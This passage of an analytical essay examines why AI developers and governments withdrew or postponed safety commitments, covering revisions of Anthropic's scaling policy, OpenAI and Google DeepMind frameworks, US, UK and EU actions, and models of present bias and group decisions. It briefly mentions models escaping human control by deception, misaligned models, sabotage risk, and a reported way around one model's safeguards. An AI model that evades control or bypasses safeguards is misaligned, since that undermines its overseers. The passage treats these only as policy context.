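Anthropic released version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024. Under the 2023 version, early signs of self-replication were enough to trigger ASL-3. The new version made them a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer believed that self-replication at the original threshold required ASL-3. Anthropic also added a threshold for AI that can do AI research.

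Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy relaxed some rules that the company had already failed to follow fully. Anthropic (2026) reports that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit, and that it had not designed the tests in one area to show the required safety margin. The new version extended the limit to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic explained that the three-month limit had made its teams test often instead of testing well. A three-day delay doesn't suggest that the old limit was very hard to meet.

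In version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It argued that dangerous capabilities do not come neatly grouped into levels, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The same version partly met the old promise by describing two capabilities that would probably require ASL-4 (substantial help for a state weapons programme and a dramatic acceleration of AI progress), but it left the ASL-4 safeguards for later.

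Anthropic had promised to have the ASL-4 tests ready before it continued training a model that had set off the ASL-3 warnings. It dropped this promise 52 days before the ASL-3 announcement. The promise came due some time before the announcement, when training of such a model continued, so Anthropic may have dropped it shortly before or shortly after it came due.

Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025, eight days before the announcement, and changed a single footnote about employees who might steal a model. In version 2.1, Anthropic had promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2 it promised controls against "basic insider risk" and excluded all "sophisticated" insiders.

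The new definition of "sophisticated" covers any insider, regardless of skill, who has standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The ASL-3 standard therefore no longer required protection against the employees best placed to copy the weights.

Anthropic called this a minor revision and justified it by the level of risk. ASL-3 addresses the danger that large numbers of people might use an unguarded model to build weapons. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than through theft. It added that only a few employees could steal a model. That is not very reassuring, since one stolen copy posted online could give everybody an unguarded model. In 2023, Anthropic saw a significant risk of catastrophe if a malicious actor stole an ASL-3 model, and designed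 its containment measures mainly to prevent theft. It may have had good reasons to change its mind, but it cited no new evidence in the changelog.

### Version 3.0 and after

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

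In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it might lower if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new policy but came to see it more favourably.

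The most expensive commitment Anthropic dropped was probably on security. Version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect a model's weights from theft by states, for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic now lists that kind of protection only as a recommendation for the industry, and its own plan is to fund ambitious research into better security.

Anthropic also dropped a requirement that would have applied sooner. Once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company (a threshold called AI R&D-4), Anthropic would have had to develop an "affirmative case", an argument that it had reduced the risk from a model with misaligned goals to an acceptable level.

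Other parts of the policy became stricter. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards and promised a Risk Report every three to six months, which would also cover models it uses only internally if they pose significant extra risks. It also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding safety goals on which it will publicly grade itself.

Anthropic released four more versions of the policy by July 2026, none of which restored the commitment to pause. In version 3.1, it clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. By version 3.4, it said it would "strongly consider" pausing in such cases. Neither statement requires Anthropic to pause, so they add little.

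The other changes strengthened some commitments and weakened others. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on safety, the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to show the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. It also narrowed the definition of dramatic acceleration, which triggers several of the remaining obligations. If AI tools only keep progress from slowing down, that does not count as dramatic acceleration, however much slower progress would be without them.

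### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. It graded each model's risk from low to critical in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk was medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would stop developing a model if its risk was still critical with safeguards.

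In April 2025, OpenAI reduced the risk grades in its framework to two, high and critical. Before release, a model with high capability now needed safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model with critical capability needed them during development too. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and covered it instead through its usage policies and rules for model behaviour. In late 2024, it had graded its o1 model medium for persuasion, one step below the grade that would have blocked a release.

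Three months after the rewrite, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with extra safeguards. It was the first product the company treated as having high capability in biology. OpenAI had rewritten its requirements shortly before they first applied, but it had kept the one that mattered in this case.

Google DeepMind described its *Frontier Safety Framework* as exploratory when it published it in May 2024. The company said that if a model came close to a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready, it would pause development or release, or take other steps to keep the model from reaching that capability without them. In February 2025, Google DeepMind recommended a security level for each dangerous capability, but added that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures. Anthropic took a similar position a year later.

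In August 2025, one of Google DeepMind's Gemini models reached the company's early-warning level for help with weapons of mass destruction. The next month, the company extended its framework to cover harmful manipulation and some internal uses of its models. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework five months earlier. If new information about the risk led one company to add manipulation and the other to remove persuasion, they must have interpreted that information very differently.

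### How close the cost was

| Change | What the company gave up or qualified | When it fell due | Time from change to due date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Three-month limit between tests | Already in force | None |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Adopting safeguards whatever others do | Early warning on weapons in August 2025 | About 6 months |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Defining the next safety level in advance | During training of the first ASL-3 model | At most 52 days, possibly already past |
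| OpenAI, April 2025 | Limits on persuasive models | No model had reached the level | Unknown |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Protection against insiders with access to weights | 22 May 2025 | 8 days |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Affirmative case about misaligned models | When Anthropic could no longer rule out AI R&D-4 | Probably short |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Security against states, or else a pause | Perhaps by early 2028 | Up to 2 years |

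The timing of version 2.2 is what present bias would predict. Changing a footnote was much easier for Anthropic than keeping the old wording and failing to meet it. In that case, it would have needed interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Without those, it would have had to delete the model's weights and pause the training of comparable models.

But the other explanations predict much the same timing. People read a security standard most carefully when they are about to certify that they meet it, so they are most likely to notice then that it is too strict. Pressure from competitors is also greatest just before a release. And an insincere company has no reason to withdraw a promise until it could be caught breaking it.

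Version 3.0 is more informative, because Anthropic gave up its most demanding obligation early. A present-biased actor has no reason to cancel a slowdown that is two years away, and would leave the promise in place until it came due. Anthropic instead kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which were already a daily burden, and dropped obligations whose main burden still lay ahead.

Present bias could still be the explanation if the relevant cost is preparation, because that cost was already due. Security against states would take years to build, so a company that wanted it by 2028 would have to start spending on it in 2026. A pause needs much less preparation, though Anthropic had promised to plan its finances for one.

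The removal of the requirement for an affirmative case is harder to interpret, because the requirement was about to apply. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if the company could not show that it hadn't.

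But the requirement may not have been very burdensome. Anthropic already had the ASL-3 security that went with it, and had promised to write sabotage risk reports for all its more capable new models. Making the affirmative case would have been a heavy burden only if Anthropic could not honestly conclude that the risk was acceptable.

Publication dates are also only a rough guide to when a company changed its mind. The campaign inside Anthropic for version 3.0 began in February 2025, three months before the ASL-3 safeguards took effect.

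### The account of the person who led the change

Holden Karnofsky ran that campaign and led the development of version 3.0. In 2023 he had worked with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, on the original idea of responsible scaling policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and spent about a year pushing for the change. Williams and Freund point to his account for the detailed reasoning behind version 3.0, though he gives his own views, not the company's.

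Karnofsky describes the new version mainly as a correction of design flaws, and he rejects two obvious alternative explanations. The first is that Anthropic was clearing the way to release a model it knew to be very dangerous. He rejects this because he does not think current AI systems pose a high risk of catastrophe. The second is that Anthropic had just discovered that adequate regulation was unlikely, which he thinks was already well known.

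Karnofsky thinks the main flaw of Anthropic's old policy was that it derived safeguards from what would keep the risk low, without considering what the company could achieve. This worked when the target was difficult but within reach. For example, making Anthropic's models resistant to jailbreaks required help from many departments with other priorities, and they cooperated because the policy made this a public goal of the whole company. Karnofsky doubts that Anthropic would otherwise have managed it, though he is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

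With ASL-4, however, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the models against state attackers by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. The staff could try measures that were unlikely to work, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the models would not reach those capabilities soon. He also felt that the prospect of a pause put pressure on the company's risk assessments. He compares the new approach to a runner who goes faster when aiming for a personal record than for a world record.

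He opposes committing Anthropic to a unilateral pause, even if the company could withstand one. He thinks some competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity, and the public would probably see it as a false alarm because Anthropic could not yet prove that the danger was great. He can imagine circumstances in which a unilateral pause would be right, but does not think anyone can specify them well enough in advance.

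Karnofsky also explains why Anthropic did not wait until the last moment to drop the commitment. He thought the old policy was distorting the company's safety work every day, and that dropping the commitment just as it became inconvenient would set a worse example for other companies. If he describes his motives accurately, the early timing was deliberate.

### Sorting the reasons

Anthropic (2026) says it changed its policy for a combination of three reasons: its capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous, the political climate had become hostile to regulation, and one company could hardly meet the higher requirements alone. In the policy itself, Anthropic gives another reason, which is that a collective action problem could make pausing alone counterproductive.

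| Stated reason | Who gives it | Closest explanation | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests cannot show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold | Anthropic, Karnofsky | Belief updating | The news is about the tests and does not make the danger smaller |
| Governments are unlikely to regulate enough | Anthropic, Karnofsky | Race pressure, after belief updating | Karnofsky denies that this was recent news |
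| One company cannot achieve the higher safeguards alone | Anthropic, Karnofsky | Belief updating about the cost | Anthropic says it expected this from the start |
| Pausing alone would let less careful developers set the pace | Anthropic, Karnofsky | Race pressure | The race was no secret in 2023 |
| The policy set targets without asking what was achievable | Karnofsky | Belief updating about the policy's design | He had doubts about some of the targets in 2023 |
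| Unilateral commitments to pause were never a good idea | Karnofsky | Cheap talk, at most | He speaks for himself, and may have meant the rest of the policy |

Anthropic and Karnofsky say they learned more about tests, governments, costs and the effects of making commitments. Neither claims that AI turned out to be less dangerous than they had thought in 2023. In the terms of the earlier example, they give reasons for a higher c or a lower κ, but not for a lower p.

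A reason that was already old by 2026 could also have arisen after the 2023 promise. Anthropic says it had hoped that by the time AI reached the higher thresholds, the world would see the danger and governments would help. If it gave up this hope in, say, early 2025, its beliefs changed after the promise, even though little changed just before version 3.0.

Present bias is not among the reasons in the table, but that is little evidence that it played no part, since an actor unaware of its bias would honestly give some other reason. Anthropic comes close to describing present bias in one passage of version 3.0. It hopes that its Roadmap will force it to do safety work that would otherwise be hard to prioritise, because this work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Someone aware of their own present bias might write this, but so might the head of any large organisation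 whose departments have different priorities. Karnofsky's story about jailbreaks fits the second explanation better.

### Checking the reasons

Anthropic and Karnofsky both wrote their accounts after making the decision, and both have a stake in it. Anthropic needs regulators, customers and employees to trust its next promise, and Karnofsky is defending his own work. Their agreement is not independent confirmation, because he led the change that Anthropic was explaining. Readers can still check both accounts against what the company wrote earlier and against each other.

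The claim that one company cannot meet the higher requirements fits poorly with what Anthropic had said earlier. In version 2.2 of its policy, published in May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it believed the safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". In February 2026, it wrote that it had recognised from the beginning that some of the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. The 2025 statement may have been mainly about ASL-3, since Anthropic had hardly defined ASL-4. Even so, readers in 2025 had no way of knowing that the company thought part of its policy might be impossible. When version 2.2 came out, Karnofsky had already been arguing for a new policy for three months.

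Anthropic later described another of its promises in weaker terms. In 2023, it committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In 2026, it said that it had intentionally left the later levels largely undefined and "hoped to develop them in more detail". By then, ASL-3 had been in force for nine months, and Anthropic had still not specified the ASL-4 safeguards.

Karnofsky also gives a reason for version 2.2 that Anthropic did not mention in its changelog. Anthropic had justified the change to the footnote entirely by the level of risk, which it thought did not warrant protection against insiders with access to model weights. Karnofsky reports that people disagreed about whether the security standard was meant to stop such insiders, and he thinks stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both reasons could be true, but Karnofsky's is about difficulty and a deadline,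 which is what present bias or race pressure would lead us to expect.

The two accounts also explain the race differently. Anthropic blames a collective action problem, in which everyone might be better off if all developers slowed down but nobody wants to go first. Karnofsky thinks some developers would take advantage of a pause, so he does not see the race as a coordination problem. If Anthropic is right, a credible agreement among the companies might bring the slowdown back. On Karnofsky's view, only an enforced rule would. Both agree that Anthropic should not commit to pausing alone, so we cannot tell from version 3.0 which of them is right.

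Two of Karnofsky's statements deserve extra weight because they are awkward for him. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing. He also admits that in 2023 he already thought security against states would be unachievable if very powerful AI arrived soon, and that he had expected the companies to object to impossible targets or find a solution later. Someone inventing a flattering story would probably leave this admission out. It is good evidence of what one influential designer of these policies believed, but much weaker evidence of what the executives who approved Anthropic's policy believed.

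Even if a company gave its reasons honestly, they would not show which ones the decision depended on. A company can have several good reasons for a retreat, each sufficient on its own, and its managers may not know what they would have done without one of them. Memos from February 2025 would be more useful than explanations from February 2026, because the memo writers were still trying to persuade colleagues and had no public decision to defend yet.

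If Anthropic's old targets failed because they were unachievable, as it said, we should expect it to stick to the new ones even when they are inconvenient, because it chose them for being achievable. In April 2026 it reported that it had met two goals on its Roadmap by launching its security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Neither goal required it to delay a model, so meeting them did little to test whether it would stick to inconvenient targets.

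## What governments announced and what they postponed or withdrew

Governments need a fifth explanation for dropped safety promises, which is a change of leadership. A new president can cancel a predecessor's policy without anyone having changed their mind. When a company drops a safety promise, its leaders are often the same people who made it.

The American, British and European promises also differed in how hard they were to undo. The United States relied on an executive order, which any later president can cancel with a signature, and Britain promised a bill. The European Union set dates in a law, and only another law could change them.

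### An American order and its cancellation

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports from companies building the most powerful AI models. The companies had to report what they were training, how they protected the model's weights, and how the model had done in red-teaming, where testers deliberately look for dangerous flaws. Until the department set its own criteria, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The order's definition of a dangerous model included any that could escape human control by deception, find and exploit software flaws, or help a novice make weapons.

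These rules did not require anyone to stop or wait. The reports were at most a first step toward a slowdown, because a government would need this kind of information before it could order one. The reports were due from late January 2024, and Biden kept the order in force for the remaining year of his term.

Donald Trump promised at a rally in December 2023 to cancel Biden's AI order "on Day One", according to The Washington Times (2024). The Republican Party put the pledge in its platform the following July, according to Fortune (2024). On 20 January 2025, hours after taking office, Trump signed *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which revoked 78 actions and listed Biden's AI order 59th. Most of the others had nothing to do with technology. In the order's opening statement of purpose, Trump objects to diversity programmes, border policy and climate rules but doesn't mention AI.

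Trump's stated reason, given three days later in *Executive Order 14179* (2025), was to remove barriers to innovation and keep the United States dominant in AI. He also told officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) called Biden's requirements unnecessarily burdensome and described Trump as "fulfilling his promise".

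In the earlier example, the slowdown's drawbacks amount to 8. If one president values its benefits at 10 and the next values them at 7, the first would announce the slowdown and the second would back out. Neither president has present bias, learns anything new or makes an insincere promise, but an outsider who treats the American government as one actor would see the same reversal as in the other four cases.

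Trump pledged to revoke Biden's order within about two months of its signature, more than a year before he could do so, and he later kept the pledge. When he made it, the drawbacks and benefits of the order both lay in the future, where present bias does not affect how they compare, so present bias does not explain why he wanted the order gone. He had also decided before 2024, so nothing he learned about AI that year can have been necessary for the decision.

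In Furusawa and Lai's model, a government is present-biased because it might lose an election. Here one party did lose, which was enough to end the policy whether or not anyone was present-biased.

### From Bletchley to Paris

Two days after Biden signed his order, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England hosted by Rishi Sunak, then Britain's Conservative prime minister. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could do serious and even catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control. They promised to study these risks together and to develop policies suited to them. They did not promise to slow AI development, and Sunak had said the week before that Britain would not rush to regulate.

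The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more specific promises. Sixteen companies, the same ones that said they would have safety frameworks by early 2025, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Ministers also agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk in time for the next summit, in France. This agreement was the closest the summits came to an if-then commitment among governments. The leaders' declaration from Seoul listed safety, innovation and inclusivity as equal goals.

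Safety was one topic among many at the Paris summit in February 2025. The summit's statement is mostly about access to AI in poorer countries, jobs, energy use and open markets. The signatories commended the two earlier summits for their work on safety but set no thresholds. About sixty countries signed, including China, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The British government objected that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

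It would be easy to read the three texts as the record of one actor losing interest.

| Summit | Host | American president | British prime minister | Nearest thing to a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Britain | Biden | Sunak | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea, with Britain | Biden | Sunak | Companies' promise to stop above a threshold; ministers' plan for shared thresholds |
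| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India | Trump | Starmer | None |

Both Britain and the United States changed government between the Seoul and Paris summits, and each host had a large say in its own agenda. Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration is not clearly a retreat, since part of its complaint was that the text was too weak on security. France is easier to interpret because Emmanuel Macron was president throughout. His government signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm, in 2023 and then organised the Paris summit around other subjects. Still, signing another country's declaration commits a government to very little, so the French may have cared more about jobs and energy all along.

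The shared thresholds are the best candidate for a real retreat. Ministers had chosen the deadline themselves, and it passed.

### The British bill

Britain moved toward binding rules when its government changed. Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models, and Keir Starmer's new government repeated the promise, more vaguely, in the King's Speech. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that legislation would come the following year and would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties.

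By February 2025 the government had delayed the bill. British newspapers reported that ministers were reluctant to diverge from the new American administration. That month the government also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June it postponed the bill again in favour of a broader one that would also cover copyright and could not be introduced before the next session of Parliament, in 2026. By the end of 2025 the government had still not introduced a bill.

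Companies never had a deadline for complying. The government, however, would have to find parliamentary time for the bill and quarrel with the companies, and possibly with Washington. All of that would start on the day ministers introduced the bill, so putting it off for a few months always spared them immediate trouble.

This looks a lot like the naive procrastinator from the first section, who kept postponing and kept promising. The same prime minister and technology secretary were in office for both postponements, since Liz Kendall replaced Kyle only in September 2025. If ministers had concluded that the danger was too small to need a law, they would have had no reason of their own to keep promising one.

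Two things weaken this reading. First, a government that never meant to legislate would also keep promising to, because promising is easier than admitting it. Second, Labour made its promise before anyone knew that Trump would win the American election in November. A British law that fitted Biden's policy could have much greater drawbacks under Trump, and if so, delay was a reasonable response.

### Europe moves its dates

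The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, with its obligations taking effect in stages. The Act classes systems as "high-risk" by their use, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Separate rules require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold, poses such risks.

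| Obligation | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, about eight months before the first high-risk deadline. It explained that the technical standards, the detailed specifications a company can follow to show that it complies, were late. Without them, companies would have had to guess how to comply. Many countries had also not yet set up the authorities that were supposed to enforce the rules. The Commission wanted the obligations to begin once the standards were ready, or on fixed final dates if the standards took too long.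 In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed that the obligations would begin on those final dates, regardless of when the standards were ready.

The delay appears to reflect changed beliefs, since late standards are new information about the cost of compliance, but the Commission's own statements complicate that explanation. In June 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that postponing parts of the Act should not be ruled out if the standards were late. In July a spokesperson said that there would be no pause and no grace period. The standards bodies were already well behind schedule by then, so the Commission did not need new information between July and November to know it had a problem.

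The new dates will provide a better test of the explanation the EU gave in 2025. If the standards are ready by 2027 and the EU postpones the rules again, that explanation will seem much less credible.

Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission when it proposed the Act in 2021, when the Act became law, and when the Commission proposed the delay. But Virkkunen took up her post in December 2024, after the Act had become law, and the Parliament that agreed to the delay was elected a few months after the previous one approved the Act.

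The EU also kept the part of the law most relevant to this subject, the rules for the most powerful models. They took effect on time, although the Commission could not fine anyone under them until August 2026. The European delay mainly postponed protections against unfair or faulty decisions in everyday life, so it was not a retreat on catastrophic risk.

### Washington turns around

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected partners. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve soon called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street firms to warn them about the model. The White House prepared an order giving the government early access to such models. On 21 May Trump called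 off the signing, saying he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. He signed a revised version on 2 June.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to examine a powerful model before they share it with other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump added a clause saying that the scheme must not be read as a mandatory licence.

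Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, welcomed the order but said that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Trump's scheme only partly restores Biden's policy. Biden made reporting compulsory and worried about models that escape human control, whereas Trump's scheme is voluntary and selects models by their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as a shift from AI safety to AI security.

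Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and a more heavily safeguarded version called Fable 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company wrote that the government's letter gave no details, but that officials seemed to have heard of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said it had seen the technique find only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases.

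Lawfare describes this as the first time the United States had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Just Security points out that a year earlier the same department had announced it would rescind Biden's AI export rule, saying the rule would have stifled innovation.

The department soon relented, letting selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Tech Policy Press quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's explanation that "appropriate safeguards are in place". The department lifted the remaining restrictions four days later. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group, and it did not launch the model broadly until July. In August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing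 System*, which is very critical of the administration, argues that companies can hardly treat the framework as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic.

All this delayed the release of models that already existed. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that clamping down just before release does not slow development. The administration had said it would not impose compulsory controls in the future and then immediately imposed one, which is the reverse of promising a slowdown and putting it off.

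The obvious explanation is new information, since Mythos had shown what such a model could do, but present bias also fits. The actor with β = 0.7 in the first section would not give up 8 now for a restriction that prevented an expected loss of 10 a period later, because β reduces that loss to 7. If the loss were due today, the actor would count the full 10 and impose the restriction. A present-biased government would therefore neglect a danger for years and then act abruptly when it arrived.

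Present bias and changed beliefs imply different policies for models that do not exist yet. A government that had simply learned how dangerous the models are should want firm rules for future ones too. Trump's rules for future models were light and voluntary, while the action against a released model was compulsory and came without warning. This slightly favors present bias, but there are other possible reasons for the difference, including a separate legal fight between the administration and Anthropic that had been going on since early in the year.

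### Consistent people, inconsistent groups

The same leaders stayed in charge in Britain and the EU, but signs of present bias in decisions there would not prove that the leaders themselves were present-biased. A cabinet and a union of 27 countries both decide as groups, and Jackson and Yariv (2011) showed in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that a group can behave as if it were present-biased when none of its members is.

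Jackson and Yariv give the example of a couple who make decisions by adding up what each option is worth to both of them. Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 per day and Patience has one of 0.8. Both are perfectly consistent. They choose between 10 units of pleasure on one day and 15 on the next, but the same numbers apply to a slowdown in which each of them loses 10 units and gains 15 a day later.

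- One day ahead, the cost is 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and the benefit is 15 × (0.5² + 0.8²) = 13.35, so they plan the slowdown.
- On the day, the cost is 10 + 10 = 20 and the benefit is 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they cancel it.

Constantine hardly cares about distant events, so Patience's opinion counts for more when the couple look far ahead. But he feels the full burden when it is immediate.

With one day's notice, the couple plan a slowdown and then cancel it only if its benefit is between about 14.6 and 15.4, a narrow range. The further ahead they plan, the more Patience's preferences dominate the plan. With very long notice, they will plan any slowdown with a benefit above 12.5 but still cancel it on the day if the benefit is below 15.4. A group that sets its safety deadlines years in advance should therefore abandon more of them than one that plans a few months ahead.

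Jackson and Yariv show that if members of a group discount the future at different rates, any collective ranking that respects unanimous preferences and does not just copy one member's must be time-inconsistent. Voting does not help, because over a rich enough set of options it produces cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They also ran experiments in which people chose on behalf of others with different discount factors. Three quarters of these planners showed a present bias, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent.

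Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, replied that this conclusion depends on a hidden assumption. They distinguish three properties:

- **Time consistency**: if a plan is best today, the rest of it is still best tomorrow.
- **Time invariance**: the group ranks possible futures in the same way whatever the date on which it does the ranking.
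- **Stationarity**: at any one date, moving two options back by the same amount does not change which is better.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. A group that gives weight to people with different discount factors cannot be stationary, so it must also give up either time invariance or consistency. Jackson and Yariv assumed time invariance, so their group had to be inconsistent. Millner and Heal would let the group give up time invariance instead.

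To do this, the group has to change its members' weights over time. A member who starts with weight wᵢ and has discount factor δᵢ must have a weight proportional to wᵢ × δᵢ^τ after τ periods. Constantine and Patience start with equal weights, so a day later their weights should be in the ratio 0.5 to 0.8, or about 38% and 62%. These weights in effect keep the couple judging the plan from the day they made it. The slowdown brings a loss of 10 on the day and a later benefit they value at 15 × (0.38 × 0.5 + 0.62 × 0.8), or about 10.3, so they go through with it.

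Millner and Heal describe twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60, which a planner splits equally between them. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her share and Bertha has saved most of hers. A time-invariant planner would consider only what each sister has now and split the remaining money equally, which most people would find unfair to Bertha. A time-consistent planner would keep the original division.

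The paper's second example is a country that finds a huge oil deposit. Each generation decides how much to extract by weighing the opinions of the people alive at the time, and earlier generations have no say. The paper presents time invariance as a description of what would really happen in this case, but does not claim that it would be right.

Governments are closer to the oil case, because every new cabinet or parliament weighs its members' opinions afresh and nobody reduces the impatient members' votes over time. A law with dates in it works a little like the original division between the twins, because it gives the patient members something that the impatient ones must openly take back. European governments had to negotiate a new law to move their deadlines, whereas British ministers could delay by not introducing a bill.

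Millner and Heal also criticise the laboratory evidence because the planners made one-off choices between fixed schedules, which can test stationarity but not consistency. To test consistency, an experimenter would have to let people choose a plan, carry out the first part, and then choose again. Similarly, a minister who opposes restrictions this year and supports them for 2030 has not yet been inconsistent.

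So even proof that a cabinet had reversed itself without any new information would not show that any minister was present-biased. This may not matter much for the choice of remedy, because Jackson and Yariv conclude that groups like these will keep reversing their decisions unless they have some way to commit themselves.

### Comparing the cases

| Change | In office at the promise | In office at the change |
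|---|---|---|
| US order revoked, January 2025 | Biden | Trump |
| British bill postponed, February and June 2025 | Starmer, with Kyle | The same |
| EU high-risk rules postponed, 2025–26 | Von der Leyen, previous Parliament | Von der Leyen, new Parliament |
| US controls on a released model, June 2026 | Trump, who had disclaimed licensing | Trump, with some different advisers |

The first American retreat should not count as evidence for any of the four original explanations, because Trump's different and openly declared preferences are enough to account for it. We don't need Jackson and Yariv's effect to explain it either, since the members of the group were replaced, and Millner and Heal note that time invariance requires successive groups to have the same make-up. The revocation doesn't show whether Biden's government was present-biased, because nobody saw what it would have done when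 faced with a really expensive restriction.

Britain and the EU retreated without a change of leader, so turnover at the top can't be the only cause of retreats. Present bias, news, competition, insincerity and disagreement within the group remain possible causes in both places. The new Parliament is another possible cause in the EU.

The 2026 tightening narrows the possible explanations further, because the president was the same. If the revocation had reflected a settled opposition to every restriction on AI, Trump's government would not have forced two models off the market seventeen months later. Mythos is the leading candidate for what changed in between, but the people around Trump changed too. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported in June 2026 that David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who had shaped the administration's AI policy, were stepping back or leaving, and that influence was passing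 to others, including Lutnick. That change of advisers complicates the comparison in the same way a change of president would, though to a lesser degree.

The cases are also not independent. If British ministers held back their bill because of Trump, his election explains the American retreat directly and the British one indirectly, even though Britain kept the same leaders. A government that dropped its promise before November 2024, or that had no reason to care about American policy, would be a cleaner case.

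## Whether beliefs about the risk fell

New information explains a retreat only if it changed the actor's beliefs before the retreat, and by enough to alter the decision. In the first section's example, a slowdown costs 8 and could avert a loss of 100, so it is worthwhile if the chance of disaster, p, is above 0.08. An actor that lowered p from 0.10 to 0.09 should still have slowed down, unless it had also learned that the slowdown would cost more or achieve less.

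Companies and cabinets rarely publish an estimate of p, but researchers and forecasters have given theirs in surveys, and a few company leaders have given theirs in public.

### Danger, timing and the use of slowing down

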